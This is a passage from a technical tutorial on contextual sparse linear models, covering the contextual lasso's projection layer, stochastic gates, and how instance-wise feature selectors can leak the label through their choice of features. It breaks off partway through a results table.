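A short list of regions can't describe a context such as a satellite image, which has no obvious threshold to split on. A neural network can take such an image, or any other z, and output one number for each coefficient. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and every layer except the last then replaces negative sums with zero. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

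After training, the network produces coefficients for a new context in a single pass, and Yao and colleagues point out that it needs no data from that context. But it will also output coefficients, without any warning, for a context unlike anything in the training data.

### Contextual explanation networks

Al-Shedivat and colleagues, who built the poverty classifier described earlier, describe two designs for such a network. In the simpler one, the network can output any coefficients. They warn that this design can overfit and produce unstable models, and that having a different model for every context makes it hard to see patterns in the data as a whole.

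The other design stores K sparse linear models b₁, …, b_K that are the same for everyone. The network outputs K weights αₖ(z), which are positive and add up to 1, and the coefficients are the weighted average

β(z) = Σₖ αₖ(z) bₖ

If the outcome is a number, this gives the same predictions as a soft mixture of linear experts, because averaging the coefficients of linear models is equivalent to averaging their predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome the predictions differ, because the logistic curve isn't straight. This approach also shares the mixture's drawback that the average uses every feature that appears in any stored model. Thompson and colleagues note that nothing in the training pushes the network towards combinations with few features.

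In practice the weights can still settle on almost one model per case. For the poverty data, Al-Shedivat and colleagues stored 16 models of 65 survey variables and used satellite images of Uganda as the context. The network nearly always picked one of two models, one mostly in and around cities and the other elsewhere, and the two gave quite different weights to variables such as the reliability of the water source. These are the results from the 2020 version of the paper:

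| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Images | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7% | 82.2% |
| Neural network | Both | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Mixture of experts | Both | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Contextual explanation network | Both | 81.5% | 84.2% |

The test set had only 142 household clusters, so the accuracy gap between the last two rows is about five clusters, and the mixture of experts has the higher AUROC. The images do seem to help when they change the weights on the survey answers, but these results aren't enough to rank the two methods that do this.

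A more serious problem arises when the context alone predicts the outcome. If the image is enough to tell poor areas from richer ones, the network can output one set of coefficients that predicts "poor" almost regardless of the survey answers, and another that predicts "not poor". Its predictions are accurate and its coefficients look like an explanation, even though the survey answers have almost no influence on the result.

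Al-Shedivat and colleagues add a term to the loss to prevent this. For each case, they hold the coefficients fixed, substitute survey answers that are plausible for the same context, and average the predicted probabilities. If the coefficients alone decide the outcome, the average stays close to 0 or 1, and the term penalises that. On a toy dataset with two stored models, the network used each model for only one class until the term was added, after which each model separated the two classes within its own contexts.

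They also prove a lower bound on how much accuracy the explanatory features add:

(δ − 1) / log₂ C − ε

Here C is the number of classes, ε is the error rate, and δ is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, that remains when only the coefficients are known. With ten classes, δ = 3 and ε = 0.05, the explanatory features contribute at least 55 percentage points of accuracy. With two classes, δ can't exceed 1, so the bound is never above zero and is uninformative for yes-or-no outcomes such as poverty. A simpler check is to train a model on z alone. If it predicts as well as the full model, the coefficients of x explain very little.

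The network in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) doesn't split the features into x and z, the arrangement that produced the misleading weights in Hammer and colleagues' simulation.

### A limit on the average

Thompson and colleagues keep the unrestricted network but limit the size of what it outputs. Their contextual lasso solves

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, xᵢᵀβ(zᵢ)) subject to (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ |βⱼ(zᵢ)| ≤ λ

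where β(z) is the output of the network and the minimisation is over the network's weights. The loss is the squared error for a numerical outcome and the logistic loss for a yes-or-no outcome. λ is a budget here, like t in the original lasso and unlike the price λ of earlier sections, so a smaller λ gives a sparser model. If β(z) were constant, this would be the ordinary lasso.

The limit applies to the average over observations, not to each observation. Suppose half the observations need coefficients whose absolute values sum to 3, and the other half need none. Setting λ = 1.5 allows this. A limit of 1.5 on every observation would cut the first group's sum in half and go unused in the second group. For the house in Mons, the fitted model often used no features between 10 pm and 6 am. An older method, the localized lasso of Makoto Yamada and colleagues (2017), gives every observation its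 own coefficients and uses a graph to keep the coefficients of similar observations close. Its penalty never removes every feature for an observation.

In the earlier example with two contexts, the true coefficients sum to 2 in each context. With λ = 2 and unlimited data, the contextual lasso recovers them exactly. With λ = 1.5, the active coefficients shrink from 1 to 0.75 and the mean squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.375. The model still uses only the two correct features in each context, whereas the pliable lasso kept all four.

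An equivalent way to see the limit is as a single price μ that every context pays. If the network is flexible enough to treat each context separately, the solution minimises half the squared error plus μ Σⱼ |βⱼ| within each context. For uncorrelated features, that means soft-thresholding the context's least-squares coefficient at

μ / v, where v is the variance of the feature within that context

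A feature that varies a tenth as much in one context as in another therefore needs a coefficient ten times as large to stay in the model in the first context. This could also explain why elevators have no effect in the model for inner Beijing.

The threshold doesn't depend on the number of cases in the context, although the noise in the estimates does. With μ = 0.1, v = 1 and a noise variance of 1, an irrelevant feature's least-squares coefficient has a standard error of 0.014 in a context with 5,000 cases and almost never exceeds the threshold. In a context with 50 cases, the standard error is 0.14 and the coefficient exceeds the threshold about half the time. In the penalized mixture of experts, by contrast, the threshold rises as an expert's share of the data falls. The contextual lasso's network reduces the problem by giving similar contexts similar coefficients, but an active set from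 a rarely seen context is still less reliable.

### The projection layer, step by step

Adding the penalty to the loss of an ordinary network would push coefficients towards zero without making them exactly zero. Training moves the weights in small steps, so an output that should be zero fluctuates around zero. An output that varies with z also tends to cross zero at isolated points instead of staying at zero.

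Thompson and colleagues get exact zeros by adding a projection layer to the end of the network. This layer takes the network's dense outputs for all the training cases, η(z₁), …, η(zₙ), and replaces them with the coefficients that satisfy the limit and have the smallest sum of squared differences from those outputs. The solution is to soft-threshold every output by the same number θ, so the only unknown is θ.

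Take two cases and three explanatory features, with λ = 1.5:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network output for case A | 3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Network output for case B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |

1. Take the absolute values of all six outputs. They sum to 7. The limit on the average allows a total of nλ = 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the outputs have to shrink.
2. Sort them from largest to smallest, which gives 3, 2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.
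3. For each k, suppose that only the k largest values survive. The threshold that would bring their total down to 3 is (sum of the k largest − 3) / k. Check whether the k-th value is above this candidate, because otherwise it couldn't survive.

| k | k-th value | Sum of the k largest | Candidate threshold | Does the k-th value survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
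| 3 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.93 | No |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.83 | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 0.76 | No |
| 6 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.67 | No |

4. Take the largest k that passes the check. Here k = 2, so θ = 1.
5. Soft-threshold all the outputs by 1. Case A gets the coefficients (2, 0, 0) and case B gets (0, 1, 0).

The absolute values now sum to 2 for case A and 1 for case B, an average of 1.5, as required. Each case uses a single, different feature. If the outputs already satisfy the limit, the formula can give a negative threshold. This would enlarge the coefficients, so an implementation has to replace a negative threshold with zero.

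This threshold works somewhat differently from the one in the ordinary lasso, where soft-thresholding shrinks the least-squares estimates by λ and so makes strong coefficients too small. In the contextual lasso, training adjusts the network's outputs so that the coefficients predict well after the projection. The network can therefore output 3 to end up with 2 when the threshold is 1. The bias towards zero comes from the limit on the average, not from the subtraction.

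Soft-thresholding also lets the model drop a feature over a whole range of contexts. Suppose the network's output for a feature is 3 − 4z, with z between 0 and 1. This output is zero only at z = 0.75. After soft-thresholding at 1, the coefficient is 2 − 4z for z below 0.5 and exactly zero for z from 0.5 to 1.

### New cases use the stored threshold

At prediction time, the model keeps θ = 1 and applies it to each new case separately. If the network's output for a new case is (1.2, −0.9, 0.4), the coefficients are (0.2, 0, 0).

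Running the projection again on this case alone would give a different answer. Its absolute values sum to 2.5, so a limit of 1.5 needs a threshold of only 0.33, and the coefficients would be (0.87, −0.57, 0.07), with all three features active. The difference would be even larger for a case with small outputs. The stored threshold removes all three features from an output of (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), but the projection would leave that output unchanged because its absolute values sum to 0.6, which is within the limit.

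Recomputing the threshold would therefore impose the limit on each case, although it was meant to hold only on average. Projecting a batch of new cases together wouldn't fix this, because the valuation of one flat would then depend on which other flats were valued at the same time. With a stored threshold, two cases with the same z always get the same coefficients.

### How training works through the projection

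Training the network requires computing how the final coefficients respond to a small change in each output. Suppose the output of 3 for case A rises to 3.1. The two largest values then sum to 5.1, the threshold becomes (5.1 − 3)/2 = 1.05, and the surviving coefficients become 2.05 and 0.95. Case A's coefficient rises by 0.05, half the increase in its output, and case B's falls by the same amount because the two cases share a budget.

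Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn (2023) prove the general rule for a closely related layer in *Contextual Directed Acyclic Graphs*. If M coefficients are active across all the cases, a small increase in the size of one active output raises the size of its own coefficient by 1 − 1/M of that amount and lowers the size of every other active coefficient by 1/M of it. Small changes to outputs below the threshold have no effect. The formula uses only the projection's result, so training doesn't have to compute gradients through the sorting step. *ProDAG* (2024) notes this for a version that limits one matrix at a time.

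Small changes to an output below the threshold don't change the coefficient, so the output of −0.8 for feature 2 in case A gets no signal from the data about whether the feature would help there. It can become active again only if the threshold falls or if changes to weights it shares with other outputs happen to push it up. A feature wrongly dropped early in training may therefore stay out, which makes the starting point important.

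### Fitting the model

Thompson and colleagues first fit the dense network, with no limit on its coefficients, and use the average sum of its absolute coefficients as the largest λ. They then lower λ to zero in equal steps, using 50 values in total in their experiments. If the largest λ is 9.8, for example, each step is 0.2. Each fit starts from the weights of the previous one, and the analyst keeps the λ with the lowest loss on a validation set.

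This warm start saves time, but they consider the better fits more important. Starting from the dense end lets the network learn how useful each feature is before the limit begins to exclude any. The sparse end would be a risky place to start because the only active coefficients would be those that happened to be largest in an untrained network.

The features have to be on a common scale, as in the ordinary lasso. If an analyst switches floor area from square metres to square feet, its coefficient becomes almost 11 times smaller and is much more likely to fall below the threshold. The paper's accompanying software, written in Julia, standardises the features automatically and converts the coefficients back to their original units.

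With large datasets, the network trains on small random batches, and the layer computes a threshold for each batch. In the worked example, case A alone would get a threshold of 1.5 and case B alone 0.5, while both together get 1. Very small batches therefore make the threshold fluctuate during training, and batches sorted by context would bias it. After training, one pass through the whole training set gives the threshold that the model stores.

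Thompson and colleagues use a small network with three hidden layers. They choose the layer width so that the number of weights is about 32 times the number of explanatory features times the number of contextual features. For the Beijing prices, with five explanatory and two contextual features, that is 320 weights, or about ten units per layer. For the house in Mons, it is 5,600 weights, or about 45 units per layer. Training stops after 30 iterations without improvement on the validation set.

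One pass through the data takes roughly as many multiplications as the number of cases times the number of weights. For the Mons data that is 11,625 × 5,600, or about 65 million, very little work for a current graphics card. In timing tests with a fixed network width, the time for all 50 values of λ grew in proportion to the number of cases and the number of explanatory features.

### Undoing the shrinkage

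Like the lasso, the contextual lasso has a relaxed version. For each λ, the analyst trains another network with the same hidden layers but no projection. Its outputs get multiplied by 1 where the contextual lasso selected the feature and by 0 elsewhere, so it uses the same features in each context but has no limit on their size. The final coefficients are

(1 − γ) × contextual lasso + γ × unshrunk network, with γ between 0 and 1

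Thompson and colleagues try 11 values of γ for each of the 50 values of λ and pick the best of the 550 combinations on the validation set. Mixing two trained networks takes almost no compute, so most of the added computation is in training the additional network for each λ.

In the two-context example with λ = 1.5, the contextual lasso gives active coefficients of 0.75 and the unshrunk network gives 1, so the relaxed version with γ = 0.5 gives 0.875. In the paper's simulations, the relaxed version predicted only slightly better but selected features more accurately, mostly in large samples. One likely reason is that, without relaxation, the only way to reduce shrinkage is to choose a larger λ, which also lets in irrelevant features.

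In the plain contextual lasso, coefficients change continuously with z because each feature's coefficient starts from zero when it enters the model. The relaxed version loses this useful property because a feature can enter the unshrunk network at full size. If its unshrunk coefficient is 1 just inside the boundary, then with γ = 0.5 the relaxed coefficient jumps by about 0.5 there. Models with hard regions have the same problem.

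### Groups, signs and missing values

Some features should enter or leave the model together, such as the five spline terms that represent each of the 16 voice measurements in the earlier Parkinson's model. The grouped version of the contextual lasso shrinks the length of each group's output vector, as the group penalty for splines does. The projection layer finds the threshold from the lengths of all the groups' vectors.

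An analyst can also constrain the sign of a coefficient. For Beijing, Thompson and colleagues required the coefficients of elevators and renovations to be zero or positive. The method sets any output with a forbidden sign to zero and then runs the usual projection, which they prove gives the exact solution. Suppose case A's output for feature 2 is −2.4 instead of −0.8. Without a sign constraint, the threshold is 1.47 and the coefficients are (1.53, −0.93, 0) for case A and (0, 0.53, 0) for case B. If feature 2's coefficient can't be negative, the −2.4 becomes zero, which frees budget for the other coefficients. The threshold falls back to 1, and the coefficients are again (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

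A zero coefficient in such a model can mean that the feature has no effect in that context, or that its estimated effect would have been negative without the constraint. Fitting the model again without the constraint shows which.

Yao and colleagues suggest treating the pattern of missing measurements as context too, so that hospitals that run different tests can share one model. In a contextual lasso, an analyst could do this by adding to z an indicator for each test that is sometimes missing, and filling the gaps in x with the test's average. The test's column is then constant wherever the test is missing, so a nonzero coefficient there would use up budget without improving the predictions. The fit should therefore drop the feature in those cases and shift weight to related measurements that are available.

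### Where it can go wrong

Thompson and colleagues list four weaknesses. The objective isn't convex, so training can end at different solutions from different random starting weights, and these can select different features. (They measured how often this happens, and a later section covers the experiment.)

Like the ordinary lasso, the contextual lasso may choose arbitrarily among highly correlated features, such as the two room sensors in the earlier example. The choice can change with z, and a reader could mistake a switch between sensors for a real change in the house. Thompson and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the squared coefficients. If two features are identical, the absolute values of their coefficients have the same sum however the effect is split, but the squares have the smallest sum when the split is even. The model therefore keeps both features with equal coefficients,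 which makes the lists of selected features longer.

The method also can't guarantee that a feature is excluded in every context, because a feature whose coefficient is zero for every training case can have a nonzero coefficient for a new one. For example, with a threshold of 1, the network's output for a feature might never exceed 0.5 in training but reach 1.3 in a context outside the range of the data, which gives a coefficient of 0.3. This matters to anyone who wants to use the model to decide which measurements to stop collecting.

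As a remedy, they propose a lasso penalty on the weights of the network's first layer. That layer takes z as input, so the penalty would remove contextual features. Removing an explanatory feature requires a penalty on the weights that lead into that feature's output. A cruder option is to delete the explanatory features that the model almost never uses and refit it.

The contextual lasso's remaining weakness is its lack of theory. Statisticians know a good deal about when the lasso predicts well and finds the right features, and they have convergence results for ordinary neural networks. Thompson and colleagues explain that the network results don't carry over because of the projection layer, and that in 2023 they knew of none for networks with such a layer.

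### What later theory covers

The closest result since then is for a neural network without the projection layer. Lin, Zhang and Michailidis (2025), in *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees*, study graphs of related variables, such as brain regions, whose links change with a context such as age. They regress each variable on all the others, using a neural network to compute the coefficients from z, so the method amounts to fitting many dense contextual linear models together.

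For squared error, their bound on the average error in the coefficients shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2m/(2m + q))

apart from logarithmic factors, where q is the number of contextual features and m measures how smooth the coefficient functions are. With m = 2, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many cases if there are two contextual features and about 11 times as many if there are ten. A neural network doesn't escape the penalty for extra contextual features that the kernel and tree methods pay. The bound also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest possible loss, which nobody can guarantee for a nonconvex problem.

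Their method selects features by deleting small coefficients after training, and they prove that this works on average if there is a clear gap between strong and weak coefficients. If every strong coefficient is at least 0.5 and every weak one at most 0.1, a cut-off of 0.3 separates them increasingly well as the sample and the network grow. The bound on the number of mistakes is proportional to one over the gap squared, so narrowing the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 makes the bound four times as large. In practice they choose the cut-off by looking for an empty stretch in a histogram of the coefficients, and the guarantee doesn't help if there isn't one.

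Deleting coefficients after training also changes the predictions, because the remaining ones were fitted together with them. Removing forty coefficients of 0.05 from independent standardised features adds 0.1 to the mean squared error. The contextual lasso avoids this by setting coefficients to zero during training.

Lin and colleagues tested how well the size of a coefficient separates real links from absent ones. They trained each method on 10,000 cases and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every real link ranks above every absent one. In a simulation with 90 variables and ten contextual features that acted nonlinearly, the network scored 0.92. A method whose coefficients are linear in z scored 0.47. Separate lassos scored 0.55, even though they were given the true groups of cases, which an analyst wouldn't know. Where context acted linearly within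 each group, separate lassos did as well as the network (0.98 each), and in one of the six settings they did better (0.85 against 0.76). The neural network therefore helps mainly when context has a complicated effect.

The application to brain scans has the same weakness as the Parkinson's data, because the roughly 660,000 snapshots of 268 brain regions come from only 549 people. The context is each person's score on an intelligence test. The estimated links between regions were denser for people with high scores. The same pattern appeared in scans of 828 other people, which is better evidence than the number of snapshots.

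Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas prove that their network with linear experts and hard switches can reproduce the true model exactly on a bounded set of inputs, for any finite number of regions along one contextual feature. The proof does not guarantee that training will find the weights that do this. In their experiment, they replaced the hard switches with smooth curves, which training requires, so the fitted network only approximates the exact construction. In their 2026 review, Yao and colleagues write that researchers only partly understand how well neural coefficient functions generalise and whether the data can determine them.

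### From a list of features to a graph

Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn extended the contextual lasso from one outcome to a system of variables. Their network takes z and outputs a table of coefficients for the effect of every variable on every other. The nonzero coefficients must form a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Their motivating example is recreational drug use. The use of one drug may predict the use of another only for people with certain personality traits, and an arrow may even point in opposite directions for different people.

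The projection layer first moves the table to a nearby one without cycles. It then soft-thresholds that table exactly as in the contextual lasso, with a limit on the average over observations and a stored threshold for new cases. This second step can't create a cycle because it only weakens or deletes arrows.

Removing the cycles takes much more computation than thresholding, because each observation needs many rounds and the work per round grows with the cube of the number of variables. Thompson, Bonilla and Kohn run these computations in parallel on a graphics card, which makes samples of thousands or tens of thousands practical. They don't interpret the arrows as causes, since that would need assumptions that the method doesn't check.

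## Selecting features with gates

In the contextual lasso, one number determines both whether a feature is in the model and how much weight it gets. Gates separate selection from weighting. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a feature, so a gate of 0 removes the feature and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. In *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates*, Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2023) use a neural network to set the gates from the context, a method they call c-STG.

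### From context to gate

With a linear predictor, the model is

ŷ = Σⱼ θⱼ sⱼ(z) xⱼ

where θⱼ is the same in every context and sⱼ(z) is the gate. For each training case the method does the following:

1. The network takes z and outputs a number μⱼ(z) for each explanatory feature.
2. The method adds noise ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ.
3. It clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so sⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ(z) + ε)).
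4. It multiplies xⱼ by sⱼ and computes the prediction.
5. It adds the penalty λ Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ(z)/σ) to the loss, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that the gate is above zero once the noise is in, so the sum is the expected number of open gates. If μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the gate is open unless the noise falls below −0.3, which is 0.6 standard deviations below its mean. The probability of that gate being open is Φ(0.6) = 0.73. The noise is only for training, and at prediction time the gate is simply μ clipped to the range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5:

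| μ | Chance the gate is open in training | Chance it is fully open | Gate at prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 |

The gates are noisy because a plain on/off switch can't be trained in small steps. A tiny change in the network's weights almost never flips a switch, but it always changes the probability that a noisy gate is open. The noise also lets the model recover features it has dropped. A gate with μ = 0 is open in half of the training draws, so it keeps getting a signal about whether the feature helps, whereas an output below the contextual lasso's threshold gets none. Finally, the noise discourages the model from pairing a nearly closed gate with a huge θ. A gate of 0.1 and a θ of 10 give a coefficient of 1, but θ also multiplies the noise in the gate by 10.

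### A penalty on the count

The lasso penalty is 20 times as large for a coefficient of 2 as for a coefficient of 0.1, whereas the gate penalty is the same for both because it depends only on whether the gate is open. If gates are strictly on or off and the features are independent and standardised, a feature is selected in a context when its squared least-squares coefficient there exceeds λ, and that coefficient is not shrunk. In the two-context example, the active coefficients therefore stay at 1 for any λ below 1, while the contextual lasso shrank them to 0.75 when its budget fell from 2 to 1.5.

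Sristi and colleagues simulated the same example with 1,000 cases and 21 added irrelevant features. Their gates selected the two correct features in each context. The contextual lasso gave those two the largest coefficients but also gave small nonzero coefficients to all the others. Sristi and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage. Shrinkage itself removes features, but reducing it requires a larger budget, which lets irrelevant features in, and this is the likely link. They did not include the relaxed contextual lasso in their comparison.

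A penalty on the count isn't always the better choice. Gates may well share the trouble that best subset selection has with weak signals.

In the basic version, the coefficient θⱼsⱼ(z) can vary between 0 and θⱼ but can't change sign, because the gate lies between 0 and 1. Sristi and colleagues also offer a weighted version, in which the network outputs both a gate and a weight wⱼ(z), and the coefficient becomes θⱼwⱼ(z)sⱼ(z). Only the weighted version can represent the pattern they report in Beijing, where being near a subway raises prices in the centre and lowers them in the outskirts.

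### Gates that never quite close

Sristi and colleagues put a sigmoid at the end of the network that computes μ, which keeps μ strictly between 0 and 1 and starts it near 0.5. At prediction time the gate equals μ, so no gate closes completely and every prediction uses every feature, some of them only slightly. The sigmoid also inflates the penalty's expected count of open gates. Φ(μ/σ) is above 0.5 for any positive μ, so the expected count for 25 features is always above 12.5, even in a context where only two features matter.

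The number of selected features then depends on a cut-off. Suppose five features have gates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.02. A cut-off of 0.5 selects two features and a cut-off of 0.1 selects four. The cut-off can also exclude an important feature. If θ is 1 for the first feature and 4 for the third, their coefficients are 0.9 and 1.8, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects the first and excludes the third. In their two analyses of neurons in the mouse motor cortex, Sristi and colleagues selected features with gates above 0.5 in one and absolute weights above 0.25 in the other.

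The point at which a feature counts as relevant also depends on the cut-off. On heart disease data with age and sex as context, Sristi and colleagues found that cholesterol became relevant at about 50 for men and after 70 for women. If a gate rises steadily from 0.1 at age 30 to 0.8 at age 80, the feature becomes relevant at 41 with a cut-off of 0.25 and at 59 with a cut-off of 0.5, although the gate doesn't change abruptly at either age.

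Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, solve this by using tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, as the output function and adding 0.5 before clipping. Any μ below −0.5 then gives a gate of exactly zero, and they report that most gates end up at 0 or 1. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, select regions of images and require the selection to be strictly on/off. They point out that a classifier can still use a dimmed pixel that may look absent to a person.

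After fitting a model with sigmoid gates, an analyst can set every gate below the cut-off to zero and measure the test loss again, so that the loss and the feature count describe the same model.

### Does a global gate average the contextual ones?

Sristi and colleagues prove several theorems that compare c-STG with its predecessor, STG, which has one gate per feature for all contexts. In one, they show that c-STG's lowest achievable loss is no higher than STG's, because c-STG's network could output the same gates in every context. This does not establish which method does better on a finite sample.

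According to another theorem, the best global gate for a linear predictor is the average of the best contextual gates, but the proof uses the same coefficients θ for both models, and STG can learn different ones. A global gate of 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a feature matters in about half the contexts.

In the two-context example, the best contextual gates for x₁ are 1 and 0, with θ₁ = 1, so the theorem predicts a global gate of 0.5. The best global gate is actually 1 or 0, depending on λ. If all four features kept θ = 1 and their global gates were open at random half the time, the mean squared error would be 2.25, the same as with no features. A global model's lowest error is 1.25, with every θ set to 0.5 and every gate fully open. Each open gate lowers the error by 0.25, so the best global model keeps all four features if λ is below 0.25 and drops all four if it is above.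 When it keeps them, each coefficient (θ times the gate) is 0.5, the average of the contextual coefficients 1 and 0.

This also fits another of their theorems, that the best probabilities for on/off gates are always 0 or 1. The version of the averaging theorem for noisy clipped gates has another gap, because it uses μ as the average gate, but with σ = 0.5 and μ = 0 the average gate in training is about 0.2.

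### Giving each case its own list

These gates depend only on z. Other methods also use x to choose features, so they can select different features for two cases in the same context.

One of them is the localized lasso. With wᵢ for the coefficients of training case i, Yamada, Takeuchi and colleagues (2016), in *Localized Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression*, solve

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀwᵢ)² + λ₁ Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ (Σₖ |wᵢₖ|)²

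The λ₁ term ties together cases that a graph links, with strength rᵢⱼ, and the λ₂ term keeps each case's list of selected features short. In their test on the toxicity of drugs to cancer cells, 48 training drugs and 1,106 genes gave about 53,000 coefficients to estimate from 48 outcomes, so the estimates depended almost entirely on the links. They linked each drug to the five with the most similar effects on gene activity.

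The localized lasso's average error over nine toxicity measures was 0.76, compared with 0.93 for the lasso. It used 63 genes across all drugs, and the lasso used 9. But in predicting the dose that kills half the cells, the lasso did slightly better for blood and breast cancer, even though it dropped every gene.

A new drug has no coefficients of its own, so the method gives it a compromise between the coefficients of the training drugs it is linked to. If it has no links, the method averages the coefficients of all the training drugs. That average includes every gene on any training drug's list, so a drug with no links gets the longest list.

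Yang and colleagues avoid this with a network that computes the gates of any case from x. Their model is called LSPIN, and its linear form is LLSPIN. Its predictor is the same for every case, and only the gates differ. They illustrate it with ten cases from two groups:

y = −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃ in group 1
y = −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅ in group 2

The model does not receive group labels, but the groups have clearly different values of x. One set of coefficients (−2, 1, −0.5, 1, −2) fits both groups once the gates switch off the irrelevant features. The example suits the model because x₃ has the same coefficient in both groups. If that coefficient were 0.5 in the second group, a linear predictor with gates between 0 and 1 could not fit both.

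Yang and colleagues also add a penalty when similar cases have different gates. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this penalty made LLSPIN's explanations change less abruptly between similar images, lowering a measure of abruptness from 0.294 to 0.098. Accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 98.2%.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the three networks used in INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2018). A selector takes all the features and outputs a probability of keeping each one, and the method samples an on/off choice for each feature from these probabilities. A predictor uses only the kept features, with the others set to zero. A third network predicts from all the features and is used only to make training less noisy. Training rewards the selector when the predictor does well compared with the third network, and penalizes it for each feature kept.

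Selecting features case by case avoids having to sort the variables into x and z, and the selected features can suit the individual person. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of breast cancer survival, the model selected age and tumour size for 57% of patients and only a measure of lymph node involvement for 1.2%.

The drawbacks matter more to someone who wants to interpret the model. The selector takes every feature as input to decide which ones to keep, so selecting only a few doesn't reduce the number that must be measured. Sristi and colleagues point out that in medicine many patients won't have had every test. To find out how the selection depends on age, a reader has to group cases by age afterwards. A coefficient also no longer gives the effect of changing its feature, because changing xⱼ can open or close gates. The most serious drawback is that the selector can encode the prediction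 in its choice of features.

### How a selection can give away the answer

Suppose x has four independent standard normal features, and y is 1 if their sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The selector receives all four and may keep only one. It keeps x₁ when the sum is positive and x₂ when it is negative:

| Features | Sum | Selector keeps | Predictor receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −1.2, 1.5, 0.6) | 1.3 | x₁ | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
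| (0.9, 0.3, −2.0, −0.5) | −1.3 | x₂ | (0, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0 |

The predictor only has to check which position isn't zero to be right every time. The model appears to explain each outcome perfectly with one feature, but the sign of x₁ or x₂ alone gives the right answer in only two thirds of cases.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that this is what the training objective rewards. If x fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor keeps at most one feature per case. To detect it, they train a separate model, EVAL-X, on inputs from which they have removed features at random, each with probability one half. Random gaps say nothing about y, so this model can only use the values it receives. They then test it on the features that the selector kept. For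 MNIST:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X, a 2018 method, keeps a fixed number of features for each case. When it kept one pixel per image, its predictor recognised digits 96% of the time, which is possible only if the choice of pixel encodes the digit. Without that code, the pixels were almost worthless, with accuracy under EVAL-X close to the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten digits. EVAL-X may be somewhat too harsh here, because it is trained on images with pixels removed at random, which almost never leaves just one pixel out of 784. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' method, trains its predictor on inputs with random gaps from the start, so the predictor can't learn a code from the selector.

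These results cast doubt on part of the evidence for LLSPIN. A linear classifier that gets 98% of digits right from a median of seven pixels is suspicious. Yang and colleagues support the selection by showing that k-means, which sorts images into groups without labels, is about 55% accurate on whole images and over 96% accurate on the selected pixels. But if the pattern of selected pixels encodes the digit, k-means would pick up that pattern too. Jethani and colleagues warn that, for this reason, retraining a model on the selected features can't detect leakage. They also warn that a network that reads a whole case and outputs linear coefficients for it can encode the answer in the coefficients.

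EVAL-X can miss a selector that computes the answer first and then picks evidence to match it, without encoding the answer in the pattern of selected features. In the four-feature example, the selector could keep a positive feature whenever the sum is positive and a negative one whenever it is negative, since such a feature always exists. The sign of the visible feature would then always be right, so EVAL-X would also score 100%.

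### Filling the gaps with random values

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies features that act as switches. In one example, temperature decides whether a café's profit depends on hot or cold drinks. The selector can keep temperature on cold days and drop it on warm ones, and the predictor learns that a missing temperature means a warm day. The predictions are just as good and use fewer features, but temperature is missing from the explanation of every warm day. The paper proves that a solution of this kind always scores better than the intended one on the training objective, and that it can hide the switch at least as often as the switch's most common setting occurs. With two equally likely settings, that is half of all cases. The proof shows only that such a solution exists, and training may not find it.

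Their remedy fills gaps with values that look real. The predictor receives

mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)rⱼ

where mⱼ is a gate between 0 and 1 and rⱼ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen training case. A dropped temperature becomes some other day's temperature, so there is no gap to read. This also makes partly closed gates more honest. A gate of 0.01 that only dims a feature can be undone by a weight of 100, but here the random value would drown the real one.

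The penalty on the gates starts near zero and grows with the square of the number of training rounds completed, so the model learns to predict before the penalty pushes it to use fewer features. The F1 score, which combines the share of relevant features found with the share of selected features that are relevant, was 97 with this schedule and 83 when the penalty grew linearly.

Ellinson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the sign of an eleventh feature decides which of the other ten matter. They trained each method on 10,000 cases and measured how often it marked the switch as important:

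| Method | Switch found | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 76 seconds |
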